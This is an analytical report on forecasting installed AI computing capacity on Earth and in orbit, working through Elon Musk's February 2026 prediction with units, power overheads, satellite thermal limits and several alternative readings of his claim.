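# Forecasting AI computing capacity on Earth and in orbit over five years

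## The February 2026 prediction and the background it needs

AI computing capacity is the amount of specialised hardware that can run artificial intelligence models at a given time. Nearly all of it is in data centres on the ground, where its growth depends on how many chips factories make and how much electricity the data centres receive. On 5 February 2026 Elon Musk, chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that capacity in orbit would exceed capacity on the ground within five years.

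Musk was answering John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who interviewed him with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Collison asked what the "on-Earth versus in-space installed AI capacity" would be in five years, a span he chose so that the orbital business would already be running. Musk remarked that five years is a long time, then said that by that point SpaceX would "probably" launch and operate, each year, "more AI in space than the cumulative total on Earth". The wording comes from Patel's transcript, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. Collison also published the conversation on his own podcast, *Cheeky Pint*, and its transcript of this exchange is identical.

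Musk also gave an absolute figure of at least "a few hundred gigawatts per year", and rising. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and Patel estimated all the computing in the world at that time at perhaps 20 to 25 gigawatts. Collison asked again whether Musk meant hundreds of gigawatts a year within five years, and Musk said yes. He thought launches from Earth could reach about a terawatt (a thousand gigawatts) a year before rocket fuel ran short. He also gave an intermediate figure of 100 gigawatts a year in "three or four years", assuming rockets would by then carry a million tons a year. He attached no probability to any of this beyond the word "probably", and the sentence about the cumulative total can be read in more than one way.

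Grid planners need these forecasts because they commit to power lines and plants years before a data centre switches on, and regulators need them to judge requests for land, spectrum and orbits. Investors already have money at stake. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion when it went public in 2026, and orbital computing was central to its pitch. People who forecast AI progress need them because the supply of computing limits how many models developers can train and run. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* also links orbital computing to the concentration of power, competition between the United States and China, and the possibility of pausing AI.

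### Why Musk expects the ground to fall behind

Musk's reason was a coming shortage of electricity. He said chip output is growing more or less exponentially while electrical output everywhere except China is nearly flat, so the world will soon have chips it cannot turn on. His interviewers suggested several ways around the shortage, and he named an obstacle to each. Utilities, he said, take a year just to study a large new connection. A company can build its own gas plant, as Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX) did for its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, but he said turbines are sold out through 2030 because only three companies cast the blades and vanes inside them. Solar farms need land, permits and panels, and he said US tariffs on imported panels run to several hundred percent. He guessed that chips would start piling up unused towards the end of 2026.

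Patel was not persuaded that any of this pointed to space. He said that enough solar panels to supply a terawatt would cover about 1% of the land area of the United States, and asked why engineering problems that nobody had ever had to solve should be easier than making more turbines. Musk replied that the obstacle to using the land was permits, and that Patel should try making more turbines and see. The argument requires comparing how fast power plants and satellites can be added, but the interview has much more about the slowness of power plants than about the speed of satellites.

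SpaceX's own growth on the ground also complicates the premise. In the webcast of its second-quarter results on 4 August 2026, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing at the end of June, up from 0.4 a year earlier. Musk expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and a total closer to 10 than to 5 by the end of 2027. His claim concerns hundreds of gigawatts, so a few more in Tennessee and Mississippi cannot refute it, but they do suggest that a builder willing to supply its own power was still some way from the limit he described.

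Chips are the other difficulty. Musk said that power is the limit until satellites can be launched in large numbers, and that chips are the limit after that, with memory chips his largest worry. He also said that a new chip factory takes about five years from the start of construction to reach high-volume production. A factory begun on the day of the interview would reach that stage in early 2031, when the prediction falls due.

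### The dates Musk and SpaceX have given

The February interview was one of several times Musk or his company put a date on orbital computing. On 19 November 2025 he appeared with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the Saudi investment forum in Washington that Boak (2025) described in *Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing*. Musk said that solar-powered satellites would be the cheapest way to do AI computing in perhaps four or five years. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis* quotes him as adding "not more than five years from now". He emphasized cost at the forum, and the Washington Examiner's *Musk plans Saudi data center as part of Trump strategy* quotes him saying that space would win on cost "long before you exhaust potential energy sources on Earth". Eleven weeks later he led with the shortage of electricity, and he had brought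 forward the date for lowest cost to "36 months or less", probably nearer 30.

The company was more cautious in its legal filings. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale, dates the first deployment of orbital computing satellites to "as early as 2028". Nine days later, CNA's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that tests would come by the end of 2027. Musk confirmed 2027 on the August webcast, saying that SpaceX expected to start launching its Starmind AI satellites "next year". On 24 August he posted that a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a computer that normally fills one tall rack, would go to orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028" (reproduced in Ehsan, *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*, 2026).

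| Date of statement | Event | Stated timing | Calendar equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Satellites become the cheapest way to do AI computing | Four or five years | November 2029 to November 2030 |
| 5 February 2026 | Space becomes the cheapest place for AI | 30 to 36 months | August 2028 to February 2029 |
| 5 February 2026 | A year's launches exceed all AI on the ground | Five years | About February 2031 |
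| 1 June 2026 | SpaceX begins deploying computing satellites | "As early as 2028" | 2028 or later |
| 4 August 2026 | SpaceX begins launching Starmind satellites | "Next year" | 2027 |
| 24 August 2026 | First Nvidia system goes to orbit | Fourth quarter of next year | October to December 2027 |

Ehsan reads the prospectus and the August post as schedules at least a year apart. That seems too strong, because December 2027 and January 2028 are consecutive months, and a single first satellite may not be what the prospectus means by deployment. The gap between the last launch date in the table and the prediction is a bigger problem. Ehsan gives the first Starmind satellite an average computing power of 175 kilowatts, and SpaceX would have a little over three years to go from that to a few hundred gigawatts, more than a million times as much. According to Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put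 a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, the US communications regulator licensed up to a million of the satellites on 25 November 2026 and set November 2033 as the deadline for the first.

### Chips, power and what the machines do

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google makes its own, called TPUs. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses thousands of these chips, along with the ordinary processors, storage, network cables, power equipment and cooling they need. This supporting equipment adds to the generating capacity required. Musk estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips require roughly a gigawatt, or about 3 kilowatts each, including networking, cooling for the hottest hour of the year and spare generators to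 cover maintenance.

People in the industry state the size of a data centre in watts, which measure how fast it uses energy. A watt-hour is the amount of energy a one-watt machine uses in an hour. A data centre that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year therefore uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours. Musk put average electricity use in the United States at about 500 gigawatts, or about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. His "gigawatts per year" means the power drawn by the new hardware that enters service each year, not an amount of energy.

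That makes it an annual addition, whereas a stock is everything installed on a given date. SpaceX's stock on the ground was 1 gigawatt at the end of March 2026 and 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, so its net addition over those three months was 0.4 gigawatts. Musk's prediction compares a single year's addition in orbit with the whole stock on the ground. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) quotes his full sentence, but the headline compares the stock in orbit with the stock on the ground. That is a weaker claim, because orbit could hold more computing than the ground after several years of launches even if no single year's launches came close to the ground total.

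A simple calculation shows how demanding the stronger claim is. Suppose chip production, measured in watts, doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. The fifth year's output (16) only just exceeds the total for the previous four (15). If most of those earlier chips stayed on the ground and still work, a year's launches can match the ground total only if production at least doubles every year and nearly all the newest chips are launched. Slower growth could be enough if owners had retired many old chips, if a large share of earlier chips had gone to orbit, or if chips had been sitting in warehouses for lack of power. Musk's electricity argument is relevant to the last case, because a power shortage would both limit the ground total that orbit has to match and free chips for launch.

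The chips do two kinds of work. Training creates or changes a model by processing examples, measuring the model's errors and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce them. Inference runs a model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. When Patel asked which of the two the satellites would do, Musk replied that most AI will be inference, and that inference already makes up most of training. Inference can be part of training because much of modern training works by trial and error. The model uses inference to attempt a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the internal numbers change only after that. SpaceX's prospectus also emphasizes inference. Its definition of an AI compute satellite lists inference among the satellite's jobs and does not mention training, though a broad phrase about other machine-learning workloads could include it.

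### Sunlight and heat in orbit

A satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and in most orbits it spends up to about a third of that time in the Earth's shadow. Solar panels produce nothing there, so the satellite has to carry batteries or pause its work. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of this. It passes close to the poles, and the Earth's slight bulge at the equator rotates the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, which matches the Earth's movement around the Sun. The satellite therefore crosses any given latitude at the same local solar time on every pass. If that time is near dawn and dusk, the satellite follows the line between day and night and sees the Sun almost continuously, apart from short eclipses in one season of the year. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at noon and midnight still passes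 through the Earth's shadow on every orbit.

A satellite can also spend less of each orbit in the Earth's shadow by flying higher. The shadow is never much wider than the Earth, so it covers a smaller part of a larger orbit. Musk had this in mind when he told Patel that the orbit need not be polar and that a satellite that goes "high enough" starts to escape the shadow.

He also said that a solar panel yields about five times as much power in space as on the ground, which is about right. Patel assumed that a panel on the ground averages 25% of its rated output after accounting for nights, seasons and clouds. Above the atmosphere, sunlight is about 1.36 times as strong as in the standard test used to rate panels, and in the right orbit it is almost continuous. Dividing 1.36 by 0.25 shows that a panel in space would yield about 5.4 times as much power, before any losses from radiation damage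 or from cells running hot.

Getting rid of heat is harder. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and on the ground moving air or water carries the heat away. A vacuum contains nothing to carry it. The satellite can only radiate, as any warm object does, by giving off infrared light from its surface. The power that a surface sheds in this way is

P = εσAT⁴

where A is the area, T the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), σ a physical constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε a number between 0 and 1 for how readily the material radiates. With ε at 0.9 and a temperature of 27 °C, each square metre sheds about 410 watts. A flat panel radiating from both faces would need roughly 210 square metres to dispose of the first Starmind satellite's 175 kilowatts, and more once it also absorbed warmth from the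 Sun and the Earth.

Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a hotter radiator can be much smaller. At 57 °C the panel needs only about 145 square metres, but the chips have to tolerate warmer coolant. Ma writes that cooling is less of an issue in space. That is fair with respect to weather, since Musk allows 40% extra power in Memphis to cope with the hottest days, but cooling in orbit depends on radiators that a rocket has to carry up.

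## What counts as installed AI capacity

Musk includes a 40% allowance for hot days when he counts a gigawatt, and other people count differently. Uptime Intelligence, a data-centre research firm, projected that generative AI would draw 5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives more than 10 gigawatts for the world's AI chips at about the same date. The research group Epoch AI, whose data The Decoder was reporting, has also published a figure of about 30 gigawatts. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Uptime Intelligence estimated what computers running generative AI actually consume, the 10 gigawatts is the rated power of the chips alone, and Epoch AI reached 30 by multiplying rated chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. Using the lowest figure for the ground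 and the most generous method for orbit could skew the comparison by a factor of six.

Before assessing Musk's prediction, a forecaster has to decide which machines count as AI capacity, how complete they must be to count, what unit to measure them in, and when to remove them from the total.

### From announcement to use

A data centre begins with an announcement, and its owner then signs contracts for land, power and chips. A manufacturer makes, sells and delivers the chips, a power supplier starts supplying the site with electricity, and finally someone runs work on it. A satellite goes through a shorter sequence of roughly similar stages.

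| On the ground | What exists at that point | Nearest stage in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or contracted | A plan, or a promise that costs money to break | Licensed |
| Manufactured, sold or delivered | Chips, possibly in a warehouse | Launched |
| Energised | Chips with power, cooling and connections, ready for work | Commissioned |
| In use | Chips running work | Operating |

Announcements are almost the only evidence for the last years of a five-year forecast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a planned data centre only after construction has started, which in practice limits its coverage to two or three years ahead. But announcements tend to come before the capacity is installed. When Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, satellite images showed cooling equipment for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.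 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the site's computing equipment at about 946 megawatts in early November, and a later Epoch AI update put it at 1,246, above the gigawatt Musk had announced.

Contracts are firmer, since breaking them costs money, but they still far exceed working capacity. In November 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, told investors that it had about 590 megawatts of active power and 2.9 gigawatts under contract (*Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) reported 1.5 gigawatts active and about 3.7 under contract by the end of June 2026. The 2025 contracts were a fair guide to where the company was going, but they were nearly five times the capacity it had at the time. Orders for generators have the same problem. SemiAnalysis'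 *xAI's Colossus 2* found about 400 megawatts of one rental firm's turbines serving xAI, against 1,140 megawatts in that firm's order book.

Sales are the best-documented stage, because chip makers report revenue every quarter. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the world's AI chips mainly on these reports, and tries to count chips that have reached the buyer, even if they may not yet be online. However, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that the figures for Google reflect manufacture, those for AMD reflect sales, and those for Amazon rest largely on data centres already built. A world total from this database therefore mixes chips counted at three different stages.

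Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service about one quarter after its sale. If the stock of chips doubles every year, the number sold therefore exceeds the number running by about 19%. A power shortage would widen the gap. If chips piled up without power, as Musk expects, a count of sold chips would overstate capacity on Earth. One sign that an estimate includes idle chips is that its total would need more power than all the world's data centres can supply.

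Energised capacity is closest to what people mean by "installed", but it is harder to measure. Epoch AI's analysts count fans and cooling towers in satellite images, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside. They think about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some of their errors have been larger. For example, when they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

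Counting only machines in use would reflect even more closely what AI developers get out of the hardware. But use changes by the hour, and owners rarely publish it. Measured capacity would also fall whenever demand fell, even if no machines had been disconnected.

Counting launches overstates the working capacity in orbit, although launches are public and easy to verify. Musk said SpaceX would "launch and be operating" the hardware, a stricter standard than the goal in the company's prospectus, which *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) quotes as to "launch 100 gigawatts of compute to space each year". After launch, a satellite has to reach its orbit, unfold its panels and radiators and pass its tests, and some will fail. If that takes three months and launches double every year, the capacity that enters service in a year is 16% below the capacity launched that year, before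 any failures. The licence for up to a million satellites is even further from working hardware than a launch is, about as far as an announcement of a project on the ground.

### Chips, speed, watts and money

The number of chips is the easiest figure to find and the easiest to misread. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. You et al. take this to mean 3 million, because Huang counted each of the two pieces of silicon inside a package as a GPU. Product names add to the confusion, since a GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs and a GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72. Even a correct count doesn't reflect differences in speed. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an Nvidia H100, while a GB300 is two and a half times as fast as an H100.

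The H100-equivalent, or H100e, corrects for this. Take the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second according to its data sheet. Halve it if the maker has quoted the "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip half of its multiplications because the numbers contain zeros in a fixed pattern. Then divide by the same figure for an H100 and multiply by the number of chips:

H100e = N × R / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

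where N is the number of chips and R is the speed of each. By NVIDIA's figures a GB300 performs 5 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second without sparsity, so it is worth 2.53 H100e.

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 8. Using fewer bits reduces precision but usually increases speed, and AI models can still work at quite low precision. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that leading laboratories now train in that format, and because the format is widely used for inference.

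Most recent chips double their speed when the width of the numbers halves, so their relative speeds are the same in either format. A GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s at 16 bits as well as at 8. But some chips do not double their speed, which can change the ranking. Google rates its TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in either format, and its later, cheaper TPU v5e at 197 trillion in 16-bit and roughly 390 trillion in 8-bit. The v4 is therefore about 40% faster at 16 bits, but the v5e is faster by about the same margin at 8 bits.

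Comparisons of 8-bit speed can also be greatly distorted, because a chip may process integers and floating-point numbers at very different speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains that Nvidia sacrificed integer speed on the GB300's chip to gain 4-bit speed. Lockwood lists 165 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for it, which would make one of the world's leading AI chips count as a twelfth of an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs perhaps 1,500 trillion, by You and colleagues' estimate, so it would count as nine times as fast as the GB300, although it is about three times slower at 16 bits. Epoch AI avoids this problem by accepting either sort of 8-bit number. Comparisons that use 4-bit speed can instead overstate the GB300's capacity. Nvidia advertises it as 7.5 times an H100 by comparing its 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed.

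These are all theoretical peak speeds. Real workloads are often limited by how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory. A GB300 does this 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so the peak-speed ratio of 2.5 looks about right for this pair. The two ratios will match less closely for other pairs of chips.

Outsiders can estimate watts from cooling equipment and permits, and grid planners need capacity in watts. IT power is the electric power that the computing equipment draws. Facility power adds cooling, power conversion losses and other loads at the site. To estimate it, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better information. Generation capacity adds any spare plant that the owner keeps. Builders that make their own electricity have to buy generation capacity, so it is the natural unit for Musk's argument about turbines,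 but it depends on the local climate and on how much failure the owner will tolerate.

People often quote capacity figures without saying which measure they mean, and the same organisation can switch measures. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre project in late 2025, it tracked facility power, which is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now leads with IT power, so comparing an old headline figure with a new one could make a site appear to have shrunk by about a quarter when nothing had changed.

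Gigawatts also understate growth when chips become more efficient. At 8 bits, a GB300 does about 25% more computing per watt than an H100, though it draws up to 1,400 watts compared with the H100's 700. A company that replaced a gigawatt of H100s with a gigawatt of GB300s would gain about 25% more computing but report no growth in power. Chip efficiency also changes how existing sites rank. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has less power (824 megawatts) but more computing (1,019,000 H100e), because the Amazon chips in New Carlisle do less per watt.

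The choice of unit matters for Musk's prediction because he compares one year's new hardware with hardware accumulated over earlier years. Suppose the ground fleet has doubled every year up to the year before the comparison, and each year's chips do 25% more computing per watt than the last. Then 100 gigawatts of the newest chips in orbit would do as much computing as 150 gigawatts of the ground fleet, so orbital capacity could exceed ground capacity in H100e while still being smaller in watts.

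The last option is to measure capacity by spending, which companies have to report and which covers everything from chips to transformers. But the cost assumed per gigawatt varies. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses $50 billion per gigawatt for SpaceX's plans. For capacity in orbit, spending does not work as a measure. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16 GPUs would cost $4.1 million to put in space in 2026 and $1.4 million on the ground, so counting dollars would credit orbit with nearly three times as much capacity for the same chips.

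### One fleet in every unit

Musk's 330,000 GB300 chips are a good worked example because he said how much power generation they need and listed most of what that figure includes. The table gives the size of the whole fleet in each unit.

| Measure | Per chip | 330,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, as packages | 1 | 330,000 |
| GPUs, by Huang's count of silicon pieces | 2 | 660,000 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8.25 × 10²⁰ |
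| 8-bit operations per second (floating point) | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.65 × 10²¹ |
| H100e at 8 bits | 2.53 | 834,000 |
| Rated chip power | 1.40 kW | 462 MW |
| Rack power | 1.88 kW | 619 MW |
| IT power | 2.14 kW | 705 MW |
| Facility power in the hottest hour | 2.99 kW | 988 MW |
| Generation with 20–25% spare | 3.6–3.7 kW | 1,185–1,234 MW |
| Musk's estimate of generation | 3.0 kW | 1,000 MW |
| Price of the chips | $38,000–49,000 | $12.5–16.2 billion |
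| Capital cost at $38 billion per GW of IT power | $81,000 | $27 billion |

After the chip itself, the next power draw to count is the rest of its rack. Seventy-two GPUs share a rack with 36 ordinary processors and the switches, network cards and fans they need. *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026) gives an operating power of 132 to 140 kilowatts for such a rack. The computer maker Lenovo gives 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155 depending on the workload. Dividing 135 by 72 gives 1.88 kilowatts per GPU, a third more than the chip alone.

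Racks also need switches to connect them, and computers for storage and management. Epoch AI adds 14% to the racks' power for these, based on NVIDIA's plan for the previous generation of racks, the GB200. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows 1.2 megawatts for a block of eight racks, which draw about 132 kilowatts each. That leaves about 144 kilowatts for the other equipment, or about 14% of the power the racks draw.

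Musk adds 40% for cooling, which matches Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, though that factor also covers lighting and electrical losses. Applying it brings the fleet's total power to 988 megawatts, almost exactly Musk's gigawatt.

But Musk also added 20 to 25% for spare generators, which brings the total to about 1.2 gigawatts. His own allowances, applied to the makers' ratings, therefore exceed his total of one gigawatt by about 20%. According to Patel's transcript, he said in the same answer that 110,000 chips need roughly 300 megawatts, which is only 2.7 kilowatts each. Working backwards from a gigawatt leaves 1.7 to 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per chip, a little less than the rating of the rack alone. Perhaps xAI's racks draw less than their rating in practice, or perhaps he was rounding. A 20% discrepancy is tolerable in a spoken estimate, and it is small next to the factor of two between the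 chip's rated power and the generating capacity needed to run it.

Leaving out layers causes the bigger errors. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt* estimated that 460 megawatts of turbines could support nearly 3,000 GB200 racks, or more than 200,000 GPUs. That allows only about 20% on top of the racks' own power. With Musk's allowances for cooling and spare generating capacity, and 14% for the network, the same turbines would support about 1,900 racks and 140,000 GPUs.

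The ratios also go out of date. Epoch AI's full chip-to-facility multiplier, 2.44, comes from the GB200, whose racks have more overhead relative to the chips than the GB300's. Applying it to the GB300 would give 3.4 kilowatts per chip instead of 3.0. For the next generation, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots 5 megawatts to 1,152 GPUs, or 4.3 kilowatts each. Dividing a 2028 power figure by 3 kilowatts will therefore overestimate the number of chips.

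### The same fleet in orbit

If SpaceX put those 330,000 chips on satellites, the chips and racks would still need 619 megawatts. Laser links between satellites might replace some of the 14% for networks and storage, but we assume the IT power stays at 705 megawatts to keep the comparison simple.

The two largest additions on the ground then disappear. A satellite has no hot afternoons in Memphis to prepare for, and it has no gas turbines that need servicing. It does have pumps that push coolant out to the radiators, and its panels have to be large enough to recharge the batteries while also running the computers. The panels lose output as radiation damages them, so the builder makes them too large at the start. The panel power needed at launch is roughly

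panel power = IT power × (1 + p) × [1 + d / (s × b)] / (1 − a)ⁿ

where p is the share for pumps and conversion losses, s the share of time in sunlight, d the share in shadow, b the fraction of stored energy that the batteries give back, a the yearly loss of panel output, and n the life of the satellite in years.

The following illustrative values allow 5% for pumps and losses, and assume that batteries return 90% of the energy stored in them and that panels lose 2% of their output a year over five years. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a satellite in an ordinary low orbit is in sunlight about 60% of the time, and that one in a dawn-to-dusk orbit is in eclipse for up to 35 minutes a day. With these figures, the fleet needs about 840 megawatts of panels in the dawn-to-dusk orbit and about 1,430 megawatts in the ordinary one.

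The computers are the same in both cases, and the same as in Memphis. Panel power is therefore no better a measure of AI capacity than turbine power, and a comparison between the two reflects differences in orbit and weather as much as differences in computing. IT power and H100e are the units that measure capacity consistently across all three.

It isn't clear which measure of power Musk is using for orbit. He told his interviewers that SpaceX was planning on 100 kilowatts per ton, which gives his 100 gigawatts at a million tons a year, but Collison's transcript contains no definition of those kilowatts. If they are IT power, 100 gigawatts would run 47 million GB300s. At the 3 kilowatts per GB300 that he allows on the ground, they would run 33 million.

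A satellite can also carry more chips than it can power. Supermicro sizes its cooling for a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts, while the first Starmind satellite is planned to average 175 kilowatts. SpaceX plans to fly "a version of" that rack, which may well be slower or smaller. If the satellite carried the full rack, it could run only about three-quarters of it at rated power, and it would be fair to count only that share. Similarly, a site on the ground with enough chips to use a gigawatt but cooling for 350 megawatts has 350 megawatts of installed capacity, even if its owner announces more.

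### What leaves the total

Chips retire, and the large databases mostly ignore it. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its running total, on the ground that recent sales swamp old ones. You and colleagues put the typical life of a chip at three to six years. If sales grow by a factor g each year and chips last L years, the share of all chips ever sold that has already retired is

1 / gᴸ

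If installations double every year and hardware lasts five years, retired hardware makes up only 3% of all the capacity ever installed, so a count for today can ignore it. If growth slowed to 30% a year for long enough, that share would approach 27%, so a forecast to 2031 should subtract retirements.

Ground and orbital capacity differ most in how failures affect the count. Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6% of the GPUs in a cluster on Earth fail each year in ways that need a person to fix them. A technician can replace the failed part, and Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to 2% of the order, so a chip that is out for a few days can stay in the count. In orbit, without repair, the same rates would remove 14 to 27% of the chips over five years. That may be pessimistic, since operators can weed out weak chips before launch and Musk says that GPUs become quite reliable once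 they are past their early failures. Still, the count must exclude failed chips on working satellites and all chips on failed satellites, even if those satellites stay in orbit for years. Counting everything launched and subtracting only what has re-entered would overstate capacity.

Idle chips count as installed capacity. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, but the unused share is still installed. A chip counts if it could start work when given some, which excludes chips in a warehouse. A satellite that pauses in the Earth's shadow is harder to classify, because it is neither broken nor waiting for customers. If it can compute for only 60% of each orbit, it should count for 60% of its capacity, because the lost time comes from a limit of the machine rather than a lack of demand.

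For annual additions, replacements matter more than retirements. If satellites last five years, as Nishball and colleagues assume, an orbital fleet needs a fifth of its capacity launched again every year to stay the same size. Musk's wording, about what SpaceX launches and operates each year, includes those replacements, even though they don't increase the total capacity in orbit.

### Servers, cars and imaging satellites

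Nearly every computer can run some AI model, so the total depends on which machines are counted. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* cites an installed base of 21 million servers in 2020, of which 1.6 million were related to AI. Including the rest would fill the count with machines that mostly run websites and databases. Ordinary processors do handle some inference, which is a reason to include them, but they are slow at it and nobody knows how much they do.

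Phones, gaming computers and cars contain AI hardware. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs and its chips for self-driving cars, which is sensible for a count of data-centre capacity, since each chip serves one owner and nobody can pool them for a large job. But Nishball and colleagues think satellites are more likely to carry small, efficient chips like those Tesla makes for its cars than mainstream data-centre GPUs. A forecaster who excluded car chips by name on the ground and then counted the same design in orbit would be comparing two different things. It is better to count chips by what they are used for. A chip counts if it is part of a shared service that runs models for users elsewhere, wherever the chip is and whoever designed it. This excludes chips that steer cars and the small processors that imaging satellites use to sort their own photographs before sending them down.

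Some limits on what is counted come from a dataset's coverage rather than a chosen definition. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Epoch AI's list of data centres covers about 46% of deployed AI capacity as of December 2026, with a 90% range from 30 to 79%. The chip sales database is broader, but it omits smaller makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel. Treating the total from one of these site lists as the world's capacity would make Musk's target look several times easier than it is.

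Double counting inflates estimates of installed capacity. AI developers rent much of their hardware, so one chip can appear in both the cloud company's total and the developer's. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing capacity that developers use from the capacity they own. A world total should count each chip once, by its location.

### The working definition

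From here on, installed AI capacity means accelerators that are in place on a stated date, with enough power, cooling and network connection to run work for users elsewhere. It excludes chips in warehouses, satellites still under test, and anything beyond repair. Idle chips count, but only up to the level their power and cooling can sustain. For satellites, that level is averaged over an orbit.

The units of installed capacity are H100 equivalents (H100e), calculated at 8-bit precision without sparsity, and gigawatts of IT power. The stock is everything that meets the definition on a given date. The annual addition is everything that first meets it during the year, including replacements. Figures for chips sold, facility power or power generation are labeled as such. Musk's 330,000 chips count as 834,000 H100e and about 0.7 gigawatts once all of them can run, whether they are in Memphis or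 in orbit.

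## Turning the prediction into questions that can be settled

Musk made his comparison three times in a few minutes, and the three versions in Patel's transcript differ in meaning. He first said that "AI in space" would each year launch the sum total of all AI on Earth, a claim that could cover any company's satellites. He then restated it as something that "we", meaning SpaceX, will launch and be operating. A little later he said that SpaceX would launch more AI than the amount on Earth "of everything else combined", this time without giving a date or mentioning a yearly rate.

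The third version seems to leave SpaceX's own data centres, which are no longer small, out of the ground total. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026), Musk said on 20 October that the company could add about 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027. This addition would make the target harder to reach under the first two versions but not under the third.

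### What the sentence can mean

The "cumulative total on Earth" could mean the stock when Musk spoke, the stock five years later, or everything ever installed, including chips no longer in use. Patel put the world's computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts but did not specify which measure of power he meant. If the stock was 25 gigawatts in February 2026, it will be 25 × g⁵ gigawatts five years later, where g is the yearly growth factor. The table shows three growth rates, on the assumption that chips last five years.

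| Ground total, in gigawatts | 30% growth a year | 50% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in February 2026 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Stock in February 2031 | 93 | 190 | 800 |
| Ever installed by February 2031 | 118 | 215 | 825 |
| Stock in December 2031 | 118 | 273 | 1,490 |

The hardest target in the table is about 60 times the easiest. We can probably set the easiest aside, because Musk began the sentence with "five years from now" and Collison had asked about capacity at that time. Counting retired chips adds only about 25 gigawatts, since the chips that retire by February 2031 are roughly those running in February 2026. Growth in capacity on the ground matters far more than either choice.

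Musk's absolute figure was "a few hundred gigawatts per year". Taking that as 300 gigawatts, a year's launches would exceed the February 2031 stock on the ground at 30% or 50% annual growth, but would be well under half of it if the stock doubles every year. The two would be equal at growth of about 64% a year. Either half of the prediction could therefore come true without the other. SpaceX could launch 300 gigawatts in a year and still fall short of the ground total, or launch only 100 and exceed a ground total that had grown by 30% a year.

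The wording "launch and be operating" makes a smaller difference, but it can still change the answer. Slashdot's headline, *Musk Predicts SpaceX Will Launch More AI Compute Per Year*, omits the requirement that the satellites be operating. Suppose SpaceX launches 300 gigawatts in 2031, its launches double every year, and each satellite needs three months of tests. About 252 gigawatts would then enter service during 2031, including satellites launched late in 2030. Only about 205 gigawatts would be both launched and working within the same calendar year, because satellites launched in the last quarter, the busiest, would still be in testing.

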